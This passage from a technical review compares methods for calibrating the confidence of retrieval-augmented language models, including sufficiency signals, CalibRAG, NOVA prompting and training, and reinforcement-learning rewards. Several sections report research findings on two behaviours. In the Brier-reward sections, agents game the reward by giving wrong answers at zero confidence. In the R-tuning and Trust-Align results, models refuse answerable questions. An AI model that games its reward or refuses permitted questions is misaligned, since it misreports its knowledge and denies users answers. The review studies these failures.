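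$$P(\text{wrong}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 - \beta_1 c - \beta_2 s)}}$$

The system answers if this probability is below a chosen limit and otherwise declines. This is equivalent to using two cutoffs for $c$, with the cutoff for sufficient context lower by $\beta_2/\beta_1$. For example, the system might require a confidence of 0.75 when the passages are sufficient and 0.95 when they are not. In the company's case, where confidence was about 0.90 after every search, the system would then accept answers after good searches and reject those after bad ones, provided that the label correctly distinguished the two.

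A developer can move the limit to suit the task. A medical service might answer only when the predicted risk is very low, while a brainstorming tool could answer nearly everything. Because the decision happens outside the model, moving the limit doesn't change the answers themselves.

Joren and colleagues obtained $c$ in two ways. For open models, they sampled 20 answers to each question and asked the model five times whether the answer was correct. That would have cost too much with commercial models, so they used a single prompt asking for the two most likely answers and their probabilities.

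The label came from FLAMe, a cheaper rater than Gemini 1.5 Pro. FLAMe matched 88% of the human labels, while Gemini matched 93%. Because FLAMe can process only short texts, Joren and colleagues split the passages into 1,600-token chunks and counted the context as sufficient if any one chunk was. This could mislabel questions whose answers combine facts from different chunks.

Joren and colleagues compared the combined method with confidence alone at different levels of coverage, the share of questions that the system answers. On HotpotQA, the label raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy by more than 5% at about 70% coverage. Gemma 2 27B gained more than 10% on the same questions, but only where accuracy was highest, which generally means that the system declined many questions. On Musique, the label did not help Gemma, and its weight in the regression was zero. Gemma answered only 18.4% of the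 Musique questions correctly, and they suggest that its confidence already identified most of the errors that either signal could predict.

False passages cause the same problem here as in Soudani and colleagues' correction. They can count as sufficient context, in which case the system would apply the lower cutoff to a wrong answer.

### Comparing uncertainty with and without passages

Instead of judging the passages directly, Zhou and colleagues look at how they affect the model. They measure its uncertainty closed-book ($U_0$) and with passages ($U_1$), and calculate the change:

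$$\Delta U = U_1 - U_0$$

If $U_0$ is low, the model probably knows the answer already and can rely on its own knowledge. The change $\Delta U$ helps show whether the passages supplied knowledge the model lacked. If neither signal suggests that the answer is known, the system applies a refusal threshold. It can therefore answer with the passages, answer without them or decline. A search over development questions sets all the thresholds.

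Each question in the test came with ten unhelpful passages. The table shows the results for the ordinary model, apparently Qwen2.5-7B. Overall accuracy counts right answers and justified refusals as successes. The last column is the share of questions the model declined to answer but should have answered.

| | Overall accuracy | Unnecessary refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book, no threshold | 42.7% | 0% |
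| Unhelpful passages, no threshold | 29.0% | 35.5% |
| Unhelpful passages, one refusal threshold | 43.7% | 77.0% |
| Unhelpful passages, full procedure | 52.3% | 28.2% |

A single refusal threshold made the system decline most of the questions it could have answered, and its overall accuracy was barely better than without search. The full procedure did much better on both measures. However, a score that combines the precision and recall of the answers rose only from 0.167 to 0.240. This is hard to reconcile with such a large drop in unnecessary refusals, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

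The test also favours the method because ignoring the passages was always the right decision, so a system that discarded good passages too often would not have been penalised. Zhou and colleagues call this setting idealised and chose it to isolate the effect of the model's own knowledge.

The procedure depends on uncertainty falling when the passages help and rising when they don't. Zhou and colleagues report that when every passage was unhelpful, the models became strongly overconfident and their confidence scores more spread out, so uncertainty may not rise reliably after a bad search. In Soudani and colleagues' experiments, agreement across samples rose even after a random passage. With a model like that, $\Delta U$ would be negative after a useless search, and the system could wrongly classify the passages as helpful. A developer should check how the model and uncertainty measure respond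 to irrelevant text before using the method.

### Predicting which document will help

A search engine ranks documents by how well they match the question, but a document that matches well can still lead to a wrong answer. In *Reliable Decision-Making via Calibration-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Jang, Cho and colleagues (2024) train a separate predictor to estimate how likely a document is to produce a right answer. Their system, CalibRAG, uses this estimate to choose a document and to tell the user how far to trust the result. The model that writes the answer is not retrained, though the predictor needs a good deal of training.

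That training uses questions with known answers from TriviaQA, SQuAD 2.0 and WikiQA. For each question, the experimenters retrieve 20 documents, and Llama-3.1-8B writes a paragraph of guidance from each one. Another copy of the model plays the user, reads the guidance and answers the original question ten times. The share of right answers becomes the training label $b$ for that document. If the simulated user is right seven times out of ten, $b$ is 0.7. The predictor's estimate $f$ is trained to minimise the log loss

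$$-\left[\,b \ln f + (1-b)\ln(1-f)\,\right]$$

which is lowest when $f = b$. Overconfident estimates therefore raise the loss, unlike a reward for right answers alone. Jang and colleagues collected 20,870 training examples in this way. They built the predictor from the answering model itself, with small added sets of weights, so it can estimate $f$ from the question and document before the model writes anything.

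For each new question, CalibRAG retrieves 20 documents and keeps the one with the highest estimate. If that estimate is below 0.50, the system can rephrase the query and search once more. The model then writes its guidance from the chosen document, and the user sees the estimate as a confidence score.

In one of the paper's examples, the question was which US president was impeached first. The top search result described the proceedings against Richard Nixon, and a model trained to state its confidence gave this document 9 out of 10. The simulated user answered "Richard Nixon". CalibRAG instead chose, with 92% confidence, a passage about Bill Clinton that mentions Andrew Johnson as the first, and the simulated user answered correctly.

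Jang and colleagues compared CalibRAG with four other methods that also required training. The table shows results on NQ with BM25. Accuracy is the share of the simulated user's decisions that were correct.

| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained to state confidence from 0 to 10 | 34.4% | 0.192 | 0.675 |
| Model trained to state confidence in words | 39.4% | 0.453 | 0.571 |
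| Model trained to judge its answer "yes" or "no" | 37.7% | 0.248 | 0.735 |
| Classifier added to the model | 37.6% | 0.349 | 0.609 |
| CalibRAG | 42.7% | 0.060 | 0.773 |

The other methods used only the top search result, while CalibRAG could choose from 20. In a fairer comparison on another question set, WebQA, the model that states its confidence as a number could also rerank the documents. Accuracy was nearly equal, at 42.4% and 43.8%, but ECE was 0.208 for the stated number and 0.057 for CalibRAG. When CalibRAG had to use the top result, its ECE was still only 0.078. Most of the improvement in calibration therefore came from the predictor's estimates, not from better documents.

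CalibRAG was less well calibrated in medicine, where both the questions and the search engine were new to the predictor. ECE was 0.241 on BioASQ and 0.225 on PubMedQA, though every rival method did worse. On medical questions from the MMLU benchmark, ECE averaged 0.063 over three training runs, but the runs differed widely (standard deviation 0.065).

These results are limited evidence about people because the user was simulated. The prompt encouraged the simulated user to rely heavily on the guidance, to imitate people's over-reliance on language models. Jang and colleagues varied the randomness of its answers to represent cautious and adventurous users, and tried two other models in the role, with similar results. But the study included no human participants, and a person may know something about the subject, notice a strange source or ignore the number.

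CalibRAG's labels depend on whether the final answer was right, not on whether the document supported it, so the predictor could in principle learn signs of a misleading document. But the training documents came from ordinary searches, which would rarely return a deliberately false one. Jang and colleagues did not test the system on invented passages. A predictor that sees only the question and the document may have little evidence that a well-written forgery is false.

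### Putting the rules in the prompt

The correction that takes the least work is an instruction in the prompt. Liu and colleagues tested their prompt containing the NOVA rules on models with no extra training. They also tested using agreement across sampled answers as the confidence score, in place of the number the model states. The table gives averages over four question sets. Each question came with three passages that a language model had written or that supported the right answer. Each cell shows ECE followed by AUROC.

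| | Plain prompt | NOVA rules in prompt | Agreement across samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.411 / 0.605 | 0.314 / 0.667 | 0.342 / 0.660 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.366 / 0.730 | 0.323 / 0.697 | 0.414 / 0.613 |
| DeepSeek (Llama 8B) | 0.407 / 0.657 | 0.373 / 0.615 | 0.190 / 0.710 |
| DeepSeek (Qwen 7B) | 0.437 / 0.654 | 0.388 / 0.571 | 0.170 / 0.709 |

The rules lowered average ECE for all four models, most for Llama. AUROC improved for Llama but fell for the other three. Those three models' confidence matched their accuracy more closely overall, but it was less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. This could leave users worse off when deciding which answers to check.

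The prompt had a similar effect with real search results. When Contriever supplied the passages, average ECE fell from 0.472 to 0.318 for Llama and from 0.517 to 0.336 for Qwen. It fell only slightly for the two DeepSeek models, from 0.429 to 0.409 and from 0.548 to 0.531, and their AUROC fell by about 0.05. Liu and colleagues' results don't explain the difference. The DeepSeek models, which reason at length, may be less likely to follow a prescribed sequence of steps.

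Agreement across samples gave the reverse pattern. It cut ECE by more than half for both DeepSeek models and raised their AUROC, but made both measures worse for Qwen. So for some models, a developer could gain more by switching to another measure of confidence than by rewording the prompt that asks for it. Asking for the answer and confidence three times, then averaging the confidence attached to the most common answer, helped much less. Average ECE fell to 0.352 for Llama, stayed about the same for Qwen and the Llama-based DeepSeek model, and rose for the other DeepSeek model.

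Neither approach deals with false passages that agree with each other.

### What each method needs

The methods' requirements differ as much as their results. Some methods work with any commercial model, while others need access to the model's internals or thousands of labelled examples.

| | Extra work for each question | Labelled data | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soudani and colleagues' correction | ten samples, a closed-book answer and three checks | 300 questions per set | probabilities for entropy, text alone for agreement |
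| Joren and colleagues' two signals | a sufficiency rating, plus one confidence prompt or about 25 calls | answers marked right or wrong | text alone |
| Zhou and colleagues' procedure | repeated answers with and without passages | a development set | text alone, if uncertainty comes from agreement |
| CalibRAG | estimates for 20 documents, sometimes a second search | about 21,000 examples | internal states |
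| NOVA rules in the prompt | a longer reply | none | text alone |
| Agreement across samples | repeated answers | none | text alone |

A developer who uses a commercial model and has no labelled data can try only the last two methods, and it would still be worth collecting a few hundred labelled questions to test whether those methods help. Once the developer has those labels, Joren and colleagues' method is probably the easiest to adapt, because its regression can also take other signals, such as a support score from MiniCheck. CalibRAG makes more sense for an organisation that runs an open model on a stable collection of documents, since it can train once and use the result for many questions.

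The published results don't show which method is best, because the experiments used different models, questions and measures of success. Soudani and colleagues measured AUROC, Joren and colleagues measured accuracy at a given coverage, and Zhou and colleagues used a mixture of right answers and refusals. Only Soudani and colleagues checked whether the correction made the model less certain of individual wrong answers than it had been closed-book. On PopQA, even with the correction, semantic entropy did not rise for 50 of the 73 errors that Llama2 repeated.

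## Can models be trained to judge passages before stating confidence?

Training helps, but it has not yet produced well-calibrated models. When Liu and colleagues trained four models to judge each passage before answering, the average expected calibration error of their stated confidence fell by 21% to 35%, to between 0.26 and 0.34. Other researchers have instead rewarded models for confidence that matches the outcome, or taught them to decline to answer. Some of these methods reduce calibration error further, but sometimes the models also give far fewer right answers.

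### Learning from a model's own best responses

The NOVA rules tell a model to ignore irrelevant passages, and to rely on its own knowledge when the passages conflict or lack the answer. Liu and colleagues put these rules in the prompt, collected the responses that followed them best, and trained each model on its own. The process had four steps:

1. *Mixing passages.* Each question came from HotpotQA and had three passages. The set contained a gold passage and at least one false one, a gold passage with partial or irrelevant ones, or only partial and irrelevant ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the unhelpful passages.
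2. *Sampling.* The model answered each question 16 times, with some randomness. Each time, it labelled every passage by whether it indicated an answer, judged whether the set pointed to a consistent answer, and only then gave its own answer and confidence.
3. *Filtering.* Five filters removed most of the responses.
4. *Fine-tuning.* The model trained on the remaining responses, which changed only small added sets of weights.

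The table shows how many of Llama-3.1-8B's responses survived each filter.

| Filter | Responses left |
|---|---|
| None | 96,000 |
| The answer, confidence and passage labels are readable | 78,200 |
| The passage judgements are correct | 35,255 |
| The reasoning mentions the rules | 28,790 |
| The confidence is the closest to the outcome for that question | 4,895 |
| The three kinds of passage set are equally common | 1,945 |

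Before the last filter, Liu and colleagues also dropped every question for which at least one of the four models had no responses left. The second filter removed more than half of Llama's readable responses, so the model often misjudged the passages before training, even when it was given the rules. The third filter is weak because it only searches for words such as "rules" and "Step 4".

The fourth filter may make the model somewhat overconfident. It keeps the response with the lowest squared difference between confidence and outcome, which is zero for a right answer given with 100% confidence. If only one of a model's 16 responses to a question is right, and it states 100% confidence, the filter can keep that response and discard the 15 wrong ones. The model then learns to state certainty on a question it gets right 6% of the time. Using the share of right answers as the target, as CalibRAG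 does, would avoid this.

### How much did NOVA training help?

Liu and colleagues tested the models on four question sets, again with three passages per question. Each cell gives average ECE followed by AUROC.

| | Plain prompt | Label-only training | NOVA training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.411 / 0.605 | 0.353 / 0.686 | 0.266 / 0.751 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.366 / 0.730 | 0.315 / 0.722 | 0.264 / 0.768 |
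| DeepSeek (Llama 8B) | 0.407 / 0.657 | 0.440 / 0.603 | 0.311 / 0.679 |
| DeepSeek (Qwen 7B) | 0.437 / 0.654 | 0.517 / 0.573 | 0.344 / 0.723 |

Calibration error remains large after training. Llama's confidence still differed from its accuracy by an average of 27 percentage points across confidence groups. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that treats an ECE above 0.25 as unsatisfactory, and all four trained models exceed that threshold.

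Putting the rules in the prompt, without training, produced between a third and two thirds of the drop in ECE, depending on the model. But it lowered AUROC for three of the four models, while training raised it for all four.

Label-only training used the same questions, answers and confidence scores as full training, but left out the reasoning in between. It helped Llama and Qwen less, and it made both DeepSeek models worse. Liu and colleagues conclude that the gains come from learning to reason about noisy passages, not from copying confidence scores. This is plausible, but label-only training removes all the reasoning, not just the passage judgements. That could especially harm the DeepSeek models, which were built to reason at length. A closer control would include reasoning that reaches the same answer and confidence without labelling the passages.

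Training seems to have helped most when the passages conflicted or lacked an answer. Liu and colleagues took the untrained Llama's responses and replaced one group at a time with the trained model's. Average ECE fell from 0.411 to 0.336 when they replaced only the responses to questions where two or more passages indicated an answer (these passages often conflicted). It fell to 0.347 for questions with no such passage and to 0.377 for questions with exactly one. Qwen, too, improved least on questions with exactly one such passage. But the sizes of the groups also affect these figures.

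### Real searches and lost accuracy

Training also improved calibration on ordinary Wikipedia searches, and by more than in the constructed test. The table shows average expected calibration error (ECE) before and after training.

| | BM25 | Contriever |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.455 → 0.249 | 0.472 → 0.193 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.463 → 0.345 | 0.517 → 0.306 |
| DeepSeek (Llama 8B) | 0.418 → 0.297 | 0.429 → 0.286 |
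| DeepSeek (Qwen 7B) | 0.520 → 0.380 | 0.548 → 0.415 |

A likely reason is that real searches often find nothing that answers the question, and the training gives a model practice in that situation. Calibration was still poor on Bamboogle, where Qwen2.5-7B's ECE with BM25 was 0.504, down from 0.703.

After training, three of the models became 1 to 2 percentage points more accurate on the constructed passages. Llama, whose calibration improved most, became about 5 points less accurate. The rules may be partly responsible for this drop, since a model that sets aside conflicting passages also sets aside any gold passage among them.

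For the two DeepSeek models, a developer could get better calibration by skipping the training and measuring agreement across samples. The average ECE of agreement was 0.190 and 0.170 in the untrained models, compared with 0.311 and 0.344 for stated confidence after training. Combining training with agreement worked well for Llama, lowering the ECE of agreement from 0.342 to 0.177. For the DeepSeek model built on Qwen, the ECE of agreement stayed at 0.170 after training, but its AUROC dropped from 0.709 to 0.533, barely better than guessing.

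### Rewarding confidence that matches the outcome

Xuan and colleagues trained search agents without asking them to judge passages at all. They used reinforcement learning, and the reward depended on whether the final answer was right and on the agent's stated confidence $q$. The plain Brier reward, which they took from earlier work, subtracts the squared error from the usual reward for a right answer:

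$$R_{\text{right}} = 1 - (1-q)^2, \qquad R_{\text{wrong}} = -q^2$$

Xuan and colleagues noticed a weakness in it. A right answer at zero confidence and a wrong answer at zero confidence both earn 0, so an agent can avoid any penalty by giving a wrong answer and admitting it. Their own margin-separated reward keeps the two apart:

$$R_{\text{right}} = 1 + \beta_1\left[1-(1-q)^2\right], \qquad R_{\text{wrong}} = -\beta_2 q^2$$

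A right answer now earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. They also tried a Brier reward with a third of the usual penalty, which leaves a smaller gap between right and wrong answers. The table compares the three rewards, with $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ both set to 1 for illustration.

| Answer and confidence | Plain Brier | One-third penalty | Margin-separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 100% | 1 | 1 | 2 |
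| Right, 50% | 0.75 | 0.92 | 1.75 |
| Right, 0% | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Wrong, 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, 50% | −0.25 | −0.08 | −0.25 |
| Wrong, 100% | −1 | −0.33 | −1 |

The margin-separated reward favours honest confidence only if $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are equal. If $\beta_1$ were twice $\beta_2$, an agent with an even chance of being right would maximise its expected reward by stating 67% confidence.

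The next table shows accuracy and ECE on NQ for the three models that Xuan and colleagues trained.

| | Correctness only | Plain Brier | One-third penalty | Margin-separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.1% / 0.528 | 22.3% / 0.091 | 44.5% / 0.307 | 45.5% / 0.303 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.7% / 0.452 | 28.5% / 0.115 | 44.2% / 0.274 | 45.5% / 0.272 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.1% / 0.363 | 65.2% / 0.221 | 67.7% / 0.281 | 69.3% / 0.238 |

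The plain Brier reward gave the two smaller models excellent calibration but reduced their number of right answers by more than a third. Qwen2.5-3B seems to have stopped producing real answers to most questions. Its ECE and Brier score were both 0.091 and its AUROC was 0.941. Together with its accuracy, these figures are consistent with a model that stated about 0% confidence on 69% of questions and got almost all of them wrong, and stated about 100% on the rest and got 71% of those right. If the low-confidence answers had been real guesses, more of them would probably have been right.

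The 7-billion-parameter model became more accurate on NQ when trained with the same reward, but its accuracy fell from 40.7% to 24.4% on SimpleQA-verified, which was not part of its training.

### Should the plain Brier reward have failed?

In theory, it should not have. If an agent has probability $p$ of being right and reports $p$ as its confidence, its expected reward is $p^2$, which is more than the 0 it would get for giving up. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives general conditions under which a reward encourages both accuracy and honest confidence. The plain Brier reward meets these conditions, but would not with any heavier penalty. If the penalty were doubled, an agent with a 30% chance of being right would have an expected reward of −0.12 for an honest attempt, so it would do better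 by giving up.

Tan and colleagues' experiments included a version of HotpotQA with two passages removed at random. They report that rewards meeting their conditions resisted this kind of gaming, while other rewards could lead a model to game some questions.

The theory describes the best strategy, which training may not find. On a question that an agent has a 10% chance of getting right, an honest attempt has an expected reward only 0.01 higher than giving up. If the agent starts out stating 90% confidence, its expected reward is −0.63. Giving up removes that loss at once, and the agent then has almost nothing to gain from trying again. Under the margin-separated reward with equal weights, the expected reward for an honest attempt is $p + p^2$, or 0.11 here. This could explain why accuracy collapsed under one reward and not the other, although neither paper tested this.

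### Simple rescaling and live search

Xuan and colleagues also compared their training with temperature scaling, which cut Qwen2.5-3B's ECE on NQ only from 0.528 to 0.500. This was a weak baseline because they set the temperature at 1.5 instead of fitting it to questions with known answers. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) used validation questions to fit a curve that converts stated confidence into accuracy, which cut closed-book ECE on PopQA from 0.618 to 0.029.

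But a fitted curve can't put answers in a better order, whereas the margin-separated reward raised Qwen2.5-3B's AUROC on NQ from 0.600 to 0.699.

On SimpleQA-verified, the margin-separated reward cut Qwen2.5-3B's ECE from 0.610 to 0.192 when the model searched the copy of Wikipedia used in training. With live web search, accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the correctness-only agents for all three models, and Xuan and colleagues report better calibration.

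They did not repeat their earlier comparison of questions whose answers stayed wrong, which had revealed the rise in confidence. The lower ECE is encouraging, but it does not show how confident the newly trained agents were in their most persistent errors.

### A reward for declining

An agent that gives a wrong answer at zero confidence is declining in an awkward way. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, let models decline openly and reward them for it when the question is too hard. They measure token-level confidence $c$, the average probability of the tokens in the answer, instead of asking the model for a number. The rewards for answering are

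$$R_{\text{right}} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(1-c)^2, \qquad R_{\text{wrong}} = -1 - \tfrac{1}{2}c^2$$

so a confident error costs up to 1.5 and an unconfident one at least 1. The reward for declining depends on how well the model does when it does answer the same question. In training, the model replies to each question 32 times. From the right and wrong answers among those replies, the method estimates the probability $u$ that the model's accuracy on the question is below 50%, and a refusal earns

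$$R_{\text{decline}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(2u - 1)$$

If 24 of the 32 replies are answers, each refusal gets a reward of almost 0.50 when 20 of those answers are wrong, and a penalty of almost 0.50 when 20 are right. If only three replies are answers and two are wrong, a refusal gets a smaller reward of 0.19 because there is less evidence.

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 examples from a question set, each with five Wikipedia passages found by Contriever. The table shows Llama's results on NQ, calculated from the published scores. TruthRL is a simpler method that gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer.

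| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.5% | 36.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthRL | 33.7% | 19.4% | 46.9% |
| CalibraRL | 26.5% | 12.1% | 61.4% |

With Llama, CalibraRL removed two thirds of the wrong answers and hardly any of the right ones, but the trained model declined most questions. Compared with TruthRL, it lost about one right answer for each wrong one it avoided, so CalibraRL's added complexity mainly made the model more cautious. Qwen benefited more. Its share of right answers minus its share of wrong ones, averaged over three question sets, was 20.9 points with CalibraRL and 15.4 with TruthRL.

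ECE fell for both models on all three sets.

| | NQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.318 → 0.193 | 0.147 → 0.133 | 0.433 → 0.348 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.444 → 0.266 | 0.239 → 0.172 | 0.513 → 0.338 |

These figures cover only the questions that the model answered, and training changed which questions it answered. On NQ, Llama's accuracy on answered questions rose from 43% to 69%, which alone could account for the drop in ECE. Its mean confidence may have risen, since the upper limit on that mean (accuracy plus ECE) went from 0.75 to 0.88. Zhang and colleagues don't give ECE for TruthRL or for a version of CalibraRL without the confidence penalty, so the penalty's effect on calibration is unclear.

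### Training models to refuse

Zhou and colleagues tested two ways of teaching Qwen2.5-7B when to decline. The first, called R-tuning, finds questions that the model gets wrong closed-book and trains it to answer them with "I don't know". No passages appear in the training prompts. The second adds passages to those prompts, and Zhou and colleagues tried four versions of it:

- *Unhelpful passages*: the model learns to answer if it already knows the answer and to decline if it doesn't.
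- *Gold passages*: the model always learns to answer.
- *Both together*: each prompt contains gold and unhelpful passages, and the model always learns to answer.
- *Combined*: the training includes the examples from the first and third versions.

They then tested each model with ten passages that lacked the answer, and again with one gold passage and nine unhelpful ones. Overall accuracy still includes justified refusals. The Brier scores now include refusals too, unlike those in their first experiment.

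| | No gold: unnecessary refusals | No gold: overall accuracy | No gold: Brier | One gold: overall accuracy | One gold: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.5% | 29.0% | 0.325 | 86.3% | 0.079 |
| R-tuning | 67.8% | 45.7% | 0.408 | 83.0% | 0.127 |
| Unhelpful passages | 27.0% | 62.0% | 0.216 | 78.7% | 0.164 |
| Gold passages | 0% | 40.0% | 0.204 | 82.7% | 0.068 |
| Both together | 0% | 43.0% | 0.189 | 82.0% | 0.085 |
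| Combined | 2.0% | 46.0% | 0.217 | 82.7% | 0.094 |

R-tuning nearly doubled the share of answerable questions that the model declined. Training with passages reduced that share, but it fell to zero in some versions because the model never declined any question. The combined version declined only 6% of all questions.

Better refusals did not come with better calibration. Without a gold passage, the model trained only on unhelpful passages declined most sensibly and had by far the highest overall accuracy, but the model trained on both kinds together had the best Brier score. With a gold passage, all the trained models were less accurate overall than the untrained one. The model trained only on unhelpful passages declined 23% of questions in this case, so it had partly learned to ignore passages, including good ones.

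Zhou and colleagues also applied their uncertainty thresholds to the trained models, which improved the results. For the model trained on unhelpful passages, overall accuracy without a gold passage rose from 62.0% to 72.9%, and unnecessary refusals fell to 17.6%.

*DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark that accepts answers from passages or from memory, found a similar drawback in models called Trust-Align, which had been trained to answer only from retrieved documents. The 3-billion-parameter version answered 22.7% of answerable questions correctly and the 7-billion one 24.5%, compared with 49.1% and 57.9% for the models they were built from. The smaller version declined 395 answerable questions, of which its original model had answered 43.2% correctly. It was trained to decline them, but doing so would frustrate a user who just wanted the answer.

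A model can also give its answer with a warning. In *GRACE*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train models to decide whether the passages are sufficient to answer the question. If they are, the model quotes the supporting sentences before answering. If not, it marks its answer as coming from its own knowledge. To build the training data, the researchers retrieved passages with several search methods. They made sure half of the passage sets contained the gold passages, and replaced any gold passages in the other half with distracting ones.

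A response in the right format earns 0.5, and a correct judgement of sufficiency earns another 1. If the passages are sufficient, the model can earn more for quoting the right sentences and answering correctly. This encourages it to call the passages sufficient when in doubt. For example, if the extra reward is 1 and the model would earn all of it, calling the passages sufficient has the higher expected reward whenever the chance that they are sufficient exceeds one in three.

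Zhao and colleagues report higher overall accuracy than earlier methods after training on about 2,000 examples. But answers from memory get no credit, even when they are right. The warning also doesn't include a probability, so users learn that the passages didn't support the answer but not how likely it is to be right.

### Larger models, longer answers and real falsehoods

All the trained models with results in this section have 3 to 8 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues and Xuan and colleagues both attribute this to computing costs. Larger models may already judge passages better, which would leave less to gain, or they may follow the training more closely. Outsiders can't use most of these methods on the leading commercial models because the training changes the model's weights.

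All the methods need a known right answer, so the tests use short questions. A long report might contain dozens of claims, some well supported by its sources and others not, and a single confidence score would be of little use for judging any one of them. Tan and colleagues describe recent work that gives each sentence its own confidence score and rewards that score according to whether the sentence is true. This approach could in principle extend to retrieved passages, but someone would have to check every sentence.

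None of the experiments isolates false passages that occur naturally. Gemini generated NOVA's false passages, and each one appeared beside a gold passage in training. The models therefore practised noticing contradictions but never saw a search that returned only a false answer. In that case, they are still prompted to follow the passage. Xuan and colleagues' agents probably did encounter false pages on the live web, but the results don't separate those cases from failed searches.

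An agent trained with outcome-based rewards that penalize it whenever it is confidently wrong can learn how often its search results mislead it, without anyone labelling the false ones. But it learns this for the source used in training, and both Xuan and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used Wikipedia. An agent that learned how far to trust Wikipedia would probably trust a less reliable source too much.
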